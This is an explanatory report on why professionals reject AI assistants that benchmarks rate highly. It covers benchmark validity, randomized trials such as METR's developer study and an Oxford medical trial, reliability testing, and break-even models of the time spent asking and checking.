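# Why domain experts reject AI assistance that benchmarks rate highly

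## Test scores, expert judgments and measured effects

Professionals often ignore, overrule or stop using AI systems that do well on tests of professional skill. In the trial described in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), a writing assistant scored 9.3 out of 10 on the court's own test and was used more than any other tool, but its user satisfaction was 77%, the lowest of the four tools with ratings.

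A satisfaction rate of 77% is a mild rejection, and there are harsher cases in courts, clinics and engineering. These cases matter to anyone buying such a tool, and they matter for safety because developers and governments use test results to judge what a model could help people do, including things they should not do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance, and automated testing in controlled settings often overestimates how useful a system is in practice.

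Three quantities diverge in these cases. A *benchmark score* is a system's result on a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Judged usefulness* is how much experts value a tool, as shown by their ratings and by whether they keep using it, override it or accept its work. The *measured effect* is the difference in time, quality or outcomes found by comparing work done with and without the tool. The Québec court has scores and ratings for its writing assistant but no measured effect, because it dropped its planned control group.

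Experts can misjudge whether a tool helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, had 16 experienced software developers do some of their work with AI tools. The developers expected the tools to speed them up, but Fortune reported that they worked more slowly. This suggests that experts' opinions of a tool, favorable or not, are poor evidence of whether it helps.

### How a benchmark produces a score

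Nobody can test an AI system on every input it might receive, so a benchmark tests it on a sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as a proxy for real-world performance. A benchmark's designers collect tasks and decide what counts as a good answer to each. They run the system on every task, mark the answers and average the marks. The marker can be a person, another AI model or an *automatic grader*, a program that marks answers without a person reading them, for example by running software tests on code.

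The resulting score depends on both the model and the set-up used to test it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists the parts of that set-up: the prompt's wording, the scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. These often differ in the products people use at work, so a doctor who dislikes a hospital's AI tool may never have used the system that was tested. Mistakes in the benchmark also affect the score. If the answer key is wrong on 5 tasks in 100, a flawless system will score about 95%.

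A score is also an estimate. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary with a fresh set of tasks, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90 tasks solved out of 100, it is 3 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 84% to 96%. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on more precise versions of this calculation and illustrated them with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. But in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, which closed in March 2026, NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

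Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't show that the tasks resemble a judge's or an engineer's daily work. For that reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats tests of capability separately from evaluations of real-world impact.

### What a randomized trial adds

Finding a measured effect requires a fair comparison between work done with AI and work done without it. Doctors who choose to use an AI tool may be younger, busier or keener on technology than colleagues who don't, and any of these differences could explain a difference in their results. A *randomized controlled trial* assigns people or tasks to "with AI" or "without AI" by chance, so that other differences even out. METR had developers name each task they intended to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

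What exactly should the trial compare? Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the utility of an AI system as a change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality or retention of skill, for one person with a given goal, setting and time. U captures lasting change if "before" means the person's ability before ever using the tool, and help with the current task if it means their unaided ability at the same moment. U could be negative on the first reading and positive on the second if people work faster with the tool but end up less skilled without it. A simple before-and-after comparison also attributes to the tool whatever people would have learned anyway, a problem researchers usually address with randomization.

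Researchers report a trial's effect with a *confidence interval*, a range of effects compatible with the data. Most studies use 95% intervals, which means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. METR (2026) reports three intervals that illustrate how to read them.

| Trial and participants | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
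|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% (slower) | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers who returned | −18% (faster) | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% (faster) | −15% to +9% |

The early 2025 interval lies wholly above zero, so the data point to a slowdown, which could be anything from trivial to severe. Both later intervals include zero, but this does not show that AI made no difference. For the returning developers, the data are consistent with a time saving of more than a third, no effect, or a small slowdown.

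A confidence interval also accounts only for random error. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, and the interval does not correct for their absence. METR thinks its late 2025 figures probably understate the speed-up and calls them "only very weak evidence" for its size.

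*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes four ways a trial can mislead. The outcome may be a poor proxy for what the study is meant to measure, as when it counts speed and ignores quality. Something other than the AI may have caused the difference, for instance when people in the group without AI quietly use a chatbot. The result may not carry over to other people, tasks or models. The statistics may also be too weak to support the claim, so the paper recommends a much stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.005) for treating a new effect as established. METR's slowdown, with an interval that starts at +2%, would not meet that threshold.

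The same guidelines offer a template for a properly limited claim, a standard that many headlines about AI and productivity would not meet. For METR's first trial, the claim would be roughly that, among 16 experienced open-source developers working between February and June 2025, permission to use AI lengthened tasks by an estimated 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with tasks on which they could not use it. Claims about other developers or later tools need more evidence.

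*Uplift* is another name for the measured effect, and the term has a history in safety work. It means how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. An *uplift study* is an experiment that measures this, often to judge whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Organisations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties the term to misuse by bad actors, and that OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, although METR's first trial found a loss.

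Benchmark scores and measured effects do sometimes agree. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations in research papers. It became saturated, meaning that top systems scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a later, small randomized study of people doing this kind of work, in which working with an agent helped participants finish faster and recover better from obstacles. The evidence is weak because the study covered only five participants and 20 papers, and all five participants were coauthors who knew when they had the AI. Still, few benchmarks are supported by even this much evidence of a measured effect.

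### Forms of rejection

"Experts reject the tool" can describe at least five different things:

- **Not adopting:** the expert never starts using it.
- **Abandoning:** the expert tries it and stops.
- **Overriding:** the expert uses it but decides against its recommendation in a given case.
- **Refusing finished work:** a reviewer turns down something the AI produced, such as a code change that passed its tests.
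- **Rating poorly:** the expert gives it bad marks, and may go on using it.

Treating one of these as a measure of another leads to errors. Someone may never have opened a tool because their workplace bans it or they lack access, so non-use doesn't show that they tried it and found it inadequate. Abandonment is better evidence of that because it follows use, but a bad interface can cause it as easily as bad answers can.

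Overrides are the easiest form of rejection to misread, because experts should override a system when it is wrong. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, an expert who overrides it 10 times could raise accuracy to 100% by correcting its 10 errors, or lower it to 80% by replacing 10 correct answers with wrong ones. The override rate is 10% in both cases. Refusal of finished work is the most direct evidence about the benchmark, at least where the reviewer looks at the same output that an automatic grader passed.

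People may regularly use a tool they don't rate favourably. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of the software developers and other technologists who use AI daily viewed it at least somewhat positively. The other 29% did not, though some of them were neutral. In Stack Overflow's full results (2026), about 22% of everyone who answered the question had an unfavourable view. 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Experts spend time and effort confirming that an output is right, so a developer may get real value from a tool and still resent having to check its work all day.

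### How common rejection is

Experts do not generally reject AI assistance in 2026. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, who have good reason to be cautious. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) puts weekly or daily use at 22.4% and reports that over a third of judges had never used any of the tools in question. In software, 80% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, and METR has had trouble finding developers who will agree to do half their tasks without it.

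All of these figures come from imperfect samples. Of the 502 judges approached, 112 replied. Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part and mostly heard of the survey through the company's own channels, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out.

Published pilots are also a selected sample, and the selection can bias the evidence for or against AI. A *deployment pilot* is a limited trial of a tool in real work before a decision on wider use. Pilots tend to recruit volunteers, as Québec's did, and volunteers are likely to be friendlier to AI than their colleagues. Organisations also have little reason to write up a pilot that came to nothing. But authors who want to show that benchmarks mislead look for failures. Mondal and Bhardwaj assembled 28 deployment cases to support that argument. Their cases establish that good scores and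 poor results can occur together, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Four explanations and where they part

When experts do reject a tool that benchmarks rate highly, there are four possible explanations. The test may measure something other than what the work requires, as Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*. The tool may do the task well but take more time than it saves, because the expert has to set it up, wait for it and check the answer. Experts may undervalue a tool that would improve their work. Or the gap between benchmark ratings and expert opinion may be temporary, and close as models and products improve and people learn to use them.

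All four explanations are consistent with a high score and an unhappy user, so more cases of that kind won't distinguish between them. They imply different answers to four further questions, roughly as follows.

| | Test measures something else | Costs more than it saves | Experts undervalue it | Gap is temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output survive expert review? | Often not | Yes, but review eats the gain | Yes, above all when reviewers don't know AI made it | More often with each generation |
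| Are overrides correct? | Mostly | No firm prediction | Mostly not | Less and less often |
| Do training and task choice change the verdict? | Task choice does | Yes, in favour of work that is quick to check | Training does, with the same tool | Less than a better model does |
| Does the gap shrink with better models? | Only if they improve at what the test leaves out | Only if checking gets cheaper | Slowly, if attitudes lag | Yes |

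The explanations can be true at the same time, and different ones can apply to different tools. A hospital's warning system might have been evaluated with a bad test, while radiologists in the same hospital wrongly overrule a good AI tool.

Some of these questions are also harder to answer than others. Judging whether an override was correct requires knowing the right answer. In medicine, a biopsy or the course of an illness sometimes reveals it later, but in much of a judge's work nothing ever does. Expert review is easier to arrange, but reviewers disagree with one another and may mark work down if they know AI wrote it. To find out whether better models close the gap, researchers would ideally have the same people do the same kind of work with an old model and then a new one. METR came close when ten of its original 16 developers took part again, but the pay had dropped from $150 an hour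 to $50, and the tasks that developers most wanted to do with AI were going missing from the data.

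## The view that benchmarks test something other than usefulness

Some researchers who study measurement think that experts often judge these systems correctly and that people misread the benchmark scores. Their central idea is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test's designers want to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A set of medical licensing questions may have good construct validity for medical knowledge but much less for helping a doctor decide what to do for a particular patient. So it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the claim its score is supposed to support.

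### What published benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well benchmarks for language models meet this standard. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what the paper claimed.

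| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
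| Offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% |

The second row matters most for the gap between scores and expert opinion. Most benchmarks use exam questions, invented puzzles or simplified versions of real tasks, so applying their scores to professional work assumes that skill on these tasks carries over. Fewer than a third of the papers made any comparison that could test that assumption.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And a benchmark can be valid even if the paper introducing it doesn't argue for its validity.

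### How a score departs from useful work

Exact-match scoring needs questions with one short right answer, but much professional work has no such answer. Two good judges, for example, can write different opinions in the same case. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, shows how much the needs of testing can shape a benchmark's content. Its organisers told contributors to submit an exact-match question only if every model in a panel got it wrong, and an AI model marks the answers against a key. This is a sensible way to build a hard exam, but it selects questions for difficulty and ease of marking, which have little to do with whether anybody needs the answers.

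Test questions also present problems that someone has already framed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a patient's own account and the tidy case that a model receives in a test. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

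Benchmark tasks also leave out colleagues and past events unless the designer thought to include them. An engineer may know, for example, that someone tried the obvious repair in March and had to undo it. Without that fact, a model can give an answer that looks excellent to the grader but is useless to the engineer.

Automatic graders reward what they can detect. Software tests check whether code runs correctly but not whether it suits the project, and maintainers reject a lot of AI-written code that passes its tests. AI graders also miss problems. *UXBench* (2026) had 26 models judge whether users had liked their exchanges with an AI assistant. All 26 tended to judge the exchanges positively and missed many that users had disliked. They were worse at noticing long-windedness or emotional insensitivity than factual mistakes.

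The answer key can be wrong as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. The exam's rule of selecting questions that models got wrong may have contributed, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them. It can happen without cheating, since Bean and colleagues point out that once a benchmark is popular, developers keep whichever techniques raise the score and so gradually fit their models to the test. Models did markedly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths problems, and an expert's own cases are always new to the model.

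Average scores are a problem even when a test has realistic tasks and perfect marking, because they count every error equally. If errors of type *i* occur with probability *pᵢ* and do harm *hᵢ*, the expected harm per task is Σ *pᵢhᵢ*, but an accuracy score in effect sets every *hᵢ* to 1. Two systems can both score 95% on 100 tasks when one makes five slips of wording and the other makes four and misses a dangerous drug interaction. A test may also miss rare errors entirely. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of including none of these mistakes (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A doctor who used the system for 20 patients a day would encounter about five of them a year.

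Some of these distortions make the model look worse. A much-publicised study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that the exam format was responsible, because it forced the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. They gave five other models the same asthma emergency in two formats, 25 times each. GPT-5.2 picked the right letter 4 times but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while both Claude models were right every time in either format. Across all 17 of their scenarios, switching to patient-style messages without exam rules raised accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points. OpenAI similarly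 objected to a critical study of ChatGPT Health on the grounds that people are supposed to use it for a conversation with follow-up questions (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026), which is essentially the same point that critics of high benchmark scores make.

### Being right once and being right every time

Chowdhury and Kumar argue that products which score well on benchmarks but disappoint in use often perform unreliably rather than poorly. A Google team has since built a test that separates the two, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The team started with social media posts that showed leading models making silly mistakes. They expanded these into 500 pilot questions, sorted them into 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, and wrote new questions for each skill.

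A new question entered Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge it easy to explain, easy for a person to solve and absurd for a leading model to fail. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Google keeps 432 questions private to limit contamination, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

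The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries allowed, they could solve every family of four questions. Under a stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The strict measure is an attempt to capture a model's worst performance, while the other two are closer to its best.

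If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The top models passed far more than that, so their errors must cluster in a few kinds of question, with most kinds answered correctly every time.

When a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of job, a user who knows which kinds can avoid them. Suppose a court clerk has 100 kinds of small routine job and a model is dependable on 86 of them. A clerk who knows which 86 can hand those over and keep the other 14. Otherwise, the clerk has to check everything or accept some errors, even if 97% of the individual answers are right, because bad answers look much like good ones. The clerk is deciding whether to trust the model with a whole kind of job, so the 86% is more relevant than the 97%, which is the chance that a randomly picked answer is right.

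The clerk could guess where a human colleague would make mistakes, since someone who can do advanced mathematics can surely count coffee mugs. That inference fails for these models, and the exam's designers picked questions on which it fails. The problem is worse in jobs with many steps. If 23 steps of different kinds each have a 97% chance of success, the job will contain an error slightly more than half the time.

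Even the strict rule leaves some doubt, because 16 correct answers in a row are, taken alone, compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. However, the designers kept questions that some model had failed, so 85.8% does not estimate reliability in everyday work. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, a problem that a lawyer working with text would rarely encounter. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, which is lower than the leading models. Neither he nor the Google team reports how often a person would get all 16 right. Kelly and colleagues expect inconsistency to cause "confusion and frustration" about where models are worth using. This is plausible, but the exam involved no users and they did not measure it.

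### Testing a person together with a model

People at work get a model's knowledge through conversation, and much of it can be lost in the exchange. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in an Oxford trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

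When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

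| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions in participants' final answers, average per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No assigned model | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The table shows two drops in accuracy. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.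 The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They tried 236 medical exam questions on matching topics, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how people did. They then replaced the participants with an AI model playing a patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their success at naming conditions bore no relation to which scenarios real people found hard. This is a reason for caution about newer benchmarks with simulated users, though they do test interaction, which question-and-answer exams leave out. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tests how well an AI assistant guides a simulated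 person through tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, got the person to the goal only 41.7% of the time, although a perfect assistant could do so every time.

The Oxford data are from August to October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Newer ones may be much better at drawing out missing details. The participants were also laypeople imagining an illness, and an expert would know better what to tell a model and which suggestion to believe.

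*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students, half of whom worked with a language model. Those students' top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. The cases and set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with the Oxford trial, but together the two trials show that a benchmark, which tests the model alone, can't replace a trial with people, because the result can change with the person using the model.

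Skill with AI may also affect how users rate it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. The most skilled users ran into failures in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, but the skilled users took on harder tasks and succeeded more often at them. They also noticed more of their failures, with 59% visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least skilled. AI models did the labelling, so the figures may reflect any blind spots they have as graders. If the pattern is real, a skilled user could get more out of a tool than a less skilled one and still have more complaints.

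### What a ranking can and cannot support

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that a score doesn't have to predict usefulness exactly, as long as higher scores go with more useful tools. Some defects, such as a faulty answer key, may also affect competing models about equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

The Oxford results give that reply little support, though three models are too few to settle it. Llama 3 came first when tested alone, Command R+ came first in conversation, and GPT-4o came first in participants' final answers. The differences in conversation and final answers are mostly within the margin of error, so the trial doesn't establish that the order reversed. But the best and worst models differed by about 8 percentage points when tested alone, and performance fell by around 60 points when people used them.

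Rankings can also reverse when a benchmark is right about both models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people per model ask for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it something difficult next.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
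| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests received | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one on every kind of request, but it looks 11.1 points worse in live use. Li splits this difference into the effect of the model on the same requests and the effect of the change in requests. In the second round, the new model gains 4.4 points on the old model's mix of requests but loses 15.6 because it receives a harder mix. A pilot's success rate can therefore make a better tool look worse than it is. A test on the same requests and a test in live use are sure to rank the models in the same order when the gain on the same requests is large compared with the possible effect of the change in requests. Li shows that a better model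 can score lower in live use, but does not show that this is common.

Model rankings also don't compare models with working without AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to compare it with current practice, which could still be better than the top model on a leaderboard. In the Oxford study, people left to their own methods named relevant conditions more often than users of any of the three models. A clear lead on a relevant benchmark is decent evidence for choosing one model over another for similar users and tasks, but much weaker evidence for using either model at all.

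Newer benchmarks meet part of the criticism by using real work. OpenAI's GDPval has models produce the kinds of documents that professionals deliver. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% on a University of California, Berkeley, test covering more than 50 industries. Realistic tasks make the content more valid, and buyers can see from low scores on them problems that exam results don't reveal. But these benchmarks still leave out the person who has to explain the job and decide whether to believe the result.

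Experts who reject a tool may be wrong even if the benchmark is flawed. The Oxford participants received a correct suggestion in roughly two-thirds of their conversations and often disregarded it. A doctor who dismisses an AI tool may have spotted a failure that no benchmark covers, or may be disregarding correct advice as those participants did.

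## The view that the tool costs more to use than it saves

An expert can accept that a tool is accurate and still be right not to use it, because asking it a question and checking the answer can take longer than doing the job without it. Benchmarks seldom count that time. On this view, experts who reject a tool have often judged correctly that it would not save them time, and the workflow around a model affects the result more than the model does.

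### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes someone *H* minutes without AI. With AI, they spend *A* minutes asking, which includes collecting the material, writing the request and waiting. They spend another *C* minutes checking the answer. If the answer turns out to be unusable, which happens with probability *q*, they do the whole task themselves. Their average time with AI is

T = A + C + qH

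The tool saves time when T is less than H, which is the same as saying

H > (A + C) / (1 − q)

Take a tool that is right 80% of the time, so that *q* is 0.2. Asking takes 5 minutes and checking takes 20.

| Average minutes per task | Less practised worker | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60 | 25 |
| Asking | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 20 | 20 |
| Redoing failures | 12 | 5 |
| Total with AI | 37 | 30 |

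The same tool with the same score saves one person 23 minutes but adds 5 minutes to the expert's work. It saves time only for people who would need more than 31.25 minutes to do the task alone. Even a perfect model wouldn't save this expert any time, because asking and checking take 25 minutes.

The example assumes that both people take the same time to check the tool's output, but experts may check faster. If this expert needed only 10 minutes to check, the total would fall to 20 minutes and the tool would save time. So the argument depends on checking being slow compared with doing the task, and an expert's speed at the task doesn't establish that. The comparison also changes from task to task. An expert who usually needs 25 minutes will sometimes face a job that takes an hour, and should then consider using the tool. Experts who compare the times correctly will therefore more often use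 a tool selectively than give it up altogether.

OpenAI's researchers applied the same formula to real professional tasks in *GDPval* (2025). The experts who supplied the tasks reported that each took them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 completed the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but this advantage shrank to 1.12 times once the researchers added the time to review each version and redo the failures. With the older GPT-4o, experts would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed.

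These figures somewhat understate the models' usefulness, because the researchers counted a model's version as a success only if graders preferred it to the expert's. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one would fail less often. But review time limits the gain, as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*. If review still takes 109 minutes, a model that answers instantly and never fails makes the work at most 3.7 times faster. The longest tasks won't necessarily yield savings either, because the models in *GDPval* beat the experts less often as tasks got longer.

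### Errors that get past the check

In the example so far, checking catches every failure. Suppose instead that it misses a tenth of them, and that each missed failure takes the equivalent of 600 minutes to fix later. That adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 600 = 12 minutes to the average task, bringing the total to 49 minutes for the less practised worker and 42 for the expert. The exact totals are slightly lower, because workers don't redo the failures they miss. The less practised worker still saves time, but the expert now takes about two-thirds longer than without the tool.

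The result is very sensitive to the share of failures that people miss. If they miss half, the missed failures add an average of 60 minutes per task, and neither person should use the tool. But people also make mistakes without AI, so only the additional errors count against the tool. If the expert working alone would also miss a 600-minute mistake in 2% of tasks, the 12 minutes would be lost with or without the tool and cancel out of the comparison.

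The figure of 600 minutes per error is a guess. Lijo avoids guessing by calculating the break-even time lost per error, which is the time saved per task divided by the additional errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error wastes less than 600 minutes.

Lijo applies this to a published trial in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because the model handled it badly. Consultants with the model and a short guide to prompting were faster, taking 26.2 minutes on average compared with 37.7 for those without it, but they were right 60.0% of the time, against 84.5%. The time saved makes up for the extra errors only if each wrong answer does less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, and it's hard to imagine many clients for whom a wrong recommendation would do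 so little harm.

A slower tool can still improve the quality of the work. In another trial that Lijo lists, physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI, but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher. A doctor who correctly judged that tool to be slow may still have been wrong to reject it for that reason.

How much should people check? Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error shrinks by the same proportion every minute. If finding an error takes *k* minutes on average, repairing it takes *r* and missing it costs *c*, the best checking time is

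k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − r)

Below the failure rate q₀, checking isn't worth the time. With *k* at 5 minutes, *r* at 10 and *c* at 600, q₀ is about 0.85%. The output of a tool that fails 20% of the time is worth checking for about 16 minutes, and that of one that fails 2% of the time for about 4. Better models therefore reduce checking time, but a tenfold cut in failures saves under 12 minutes. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.85%, a user would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no failures. These numbers come from a simplified model that Lijo tested only on AI reviewers, so people may check quite differently.

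Small differences between people can also lead them to opposite decisions about the same tool. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to hand to an AI and how carefully to check it. In the basic model, each share of work handed over brings the same net gain or loss, so the best choice is to hand over everything or nothing. A slight difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can turn the gain into a loss, so colleagues who use a tool and colleagues who refuse it may both be acting rationally.

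### What raises each cost

Asking takes longest when the expert knows things that the tool doesn't. An engineer who remembers that a repair failed last March has to write that down, along with anything else that might matter, before the tool can give a sensible answer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this work would remain even if a computer could check every answer, because somebody would still have to specify what a novel task requires. Routine work needs less explanation. Separate logins and copying between systems add time to every use.

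Even short delays matter in work made up of many brief encounters. Thomas Kingsley, who directs applied AI at UCLA Health, told MDLinx (*AI tools that died once they met the reality of clinical workflow*) that a perfectly accurate model would "quietly die on the vine" if it added 30 seconds per patient. If the model changed the doctor's decision for one patient in 100, each changed decision would require 50 minutes of extra work. The hospital might consider that time very well spent, but the doctor would experience 99 interruptions that didn't change a decision.

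Checking takes the most effort when the user has to start from scratch. If a summary of a 300-page case file gives no page references, the user can confirm it only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. References, software tests and marked-up changes make an answer easier to check without making it more accurate.

Employers' rules also require some of the checking. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes clinicians who have to acknowledge alerts about things they already know and explain in writing why they disagree. Dozens of alerts can arrive in a shift in hospital wards and intensive care. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate, and concludes that resistance to such systems is often reasonable. The article is a perspective piece, and the studies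 behind it mostly report associations, so overstretched departments may just have both more alerts and more exhausted staff.

Redoing a failure can take more work than the rule allows, which makes the redo term larger than *qH*. An expert who abandons a bad draft before reading far loses little, but one who tries to repair it has to understand somebody else's work first. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a data scientist said of going back into a process built by AI, "It's actually a friction".

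Liability affects who bears the consequences of a missed error. In research by Shared CAIRE, a project on AI decision support in healthcare, clinicians and actors playing patients agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Such a clinician has good reason to check thoroughly or avoid the tool, even if the hospital would gain from its use. But liability can also encourage people to follow the tool. Modi notes that when disagreeing with an AI requires more paperwork than agreeing, following it can seem safer. Huang and colleagues show that a rational worker may check too little when the employer bears the losses from mistakes.

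### Whether experts pay more and gain less

Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. Participants had 30 minutes for the task, which the company had used in hiring. The data didn't show who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Without intervention, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's apparent accuracy of at least 90% was meaningless.

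The eight participants who reported the most expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned what the agent did. Only two of the eight produced a full working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding their own work, while novices scored 22%. Across the whole group, people with high understanding submitted work that was 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Ma and colleagues call this trade-off the "diligence tax".

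This view would predict that result if experts spend time on checking that novices skip. It's less clear that the checking was worth the time. Experts' work scored only modestly higher for validity than novices' (59% against 50%), and three of the eight experts showed no understanding of what they had submitted. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 left the hidden flaw in it without noticing, including four experts. By comparison, the one-in-ten miss rate in the worked example looks optimistic.

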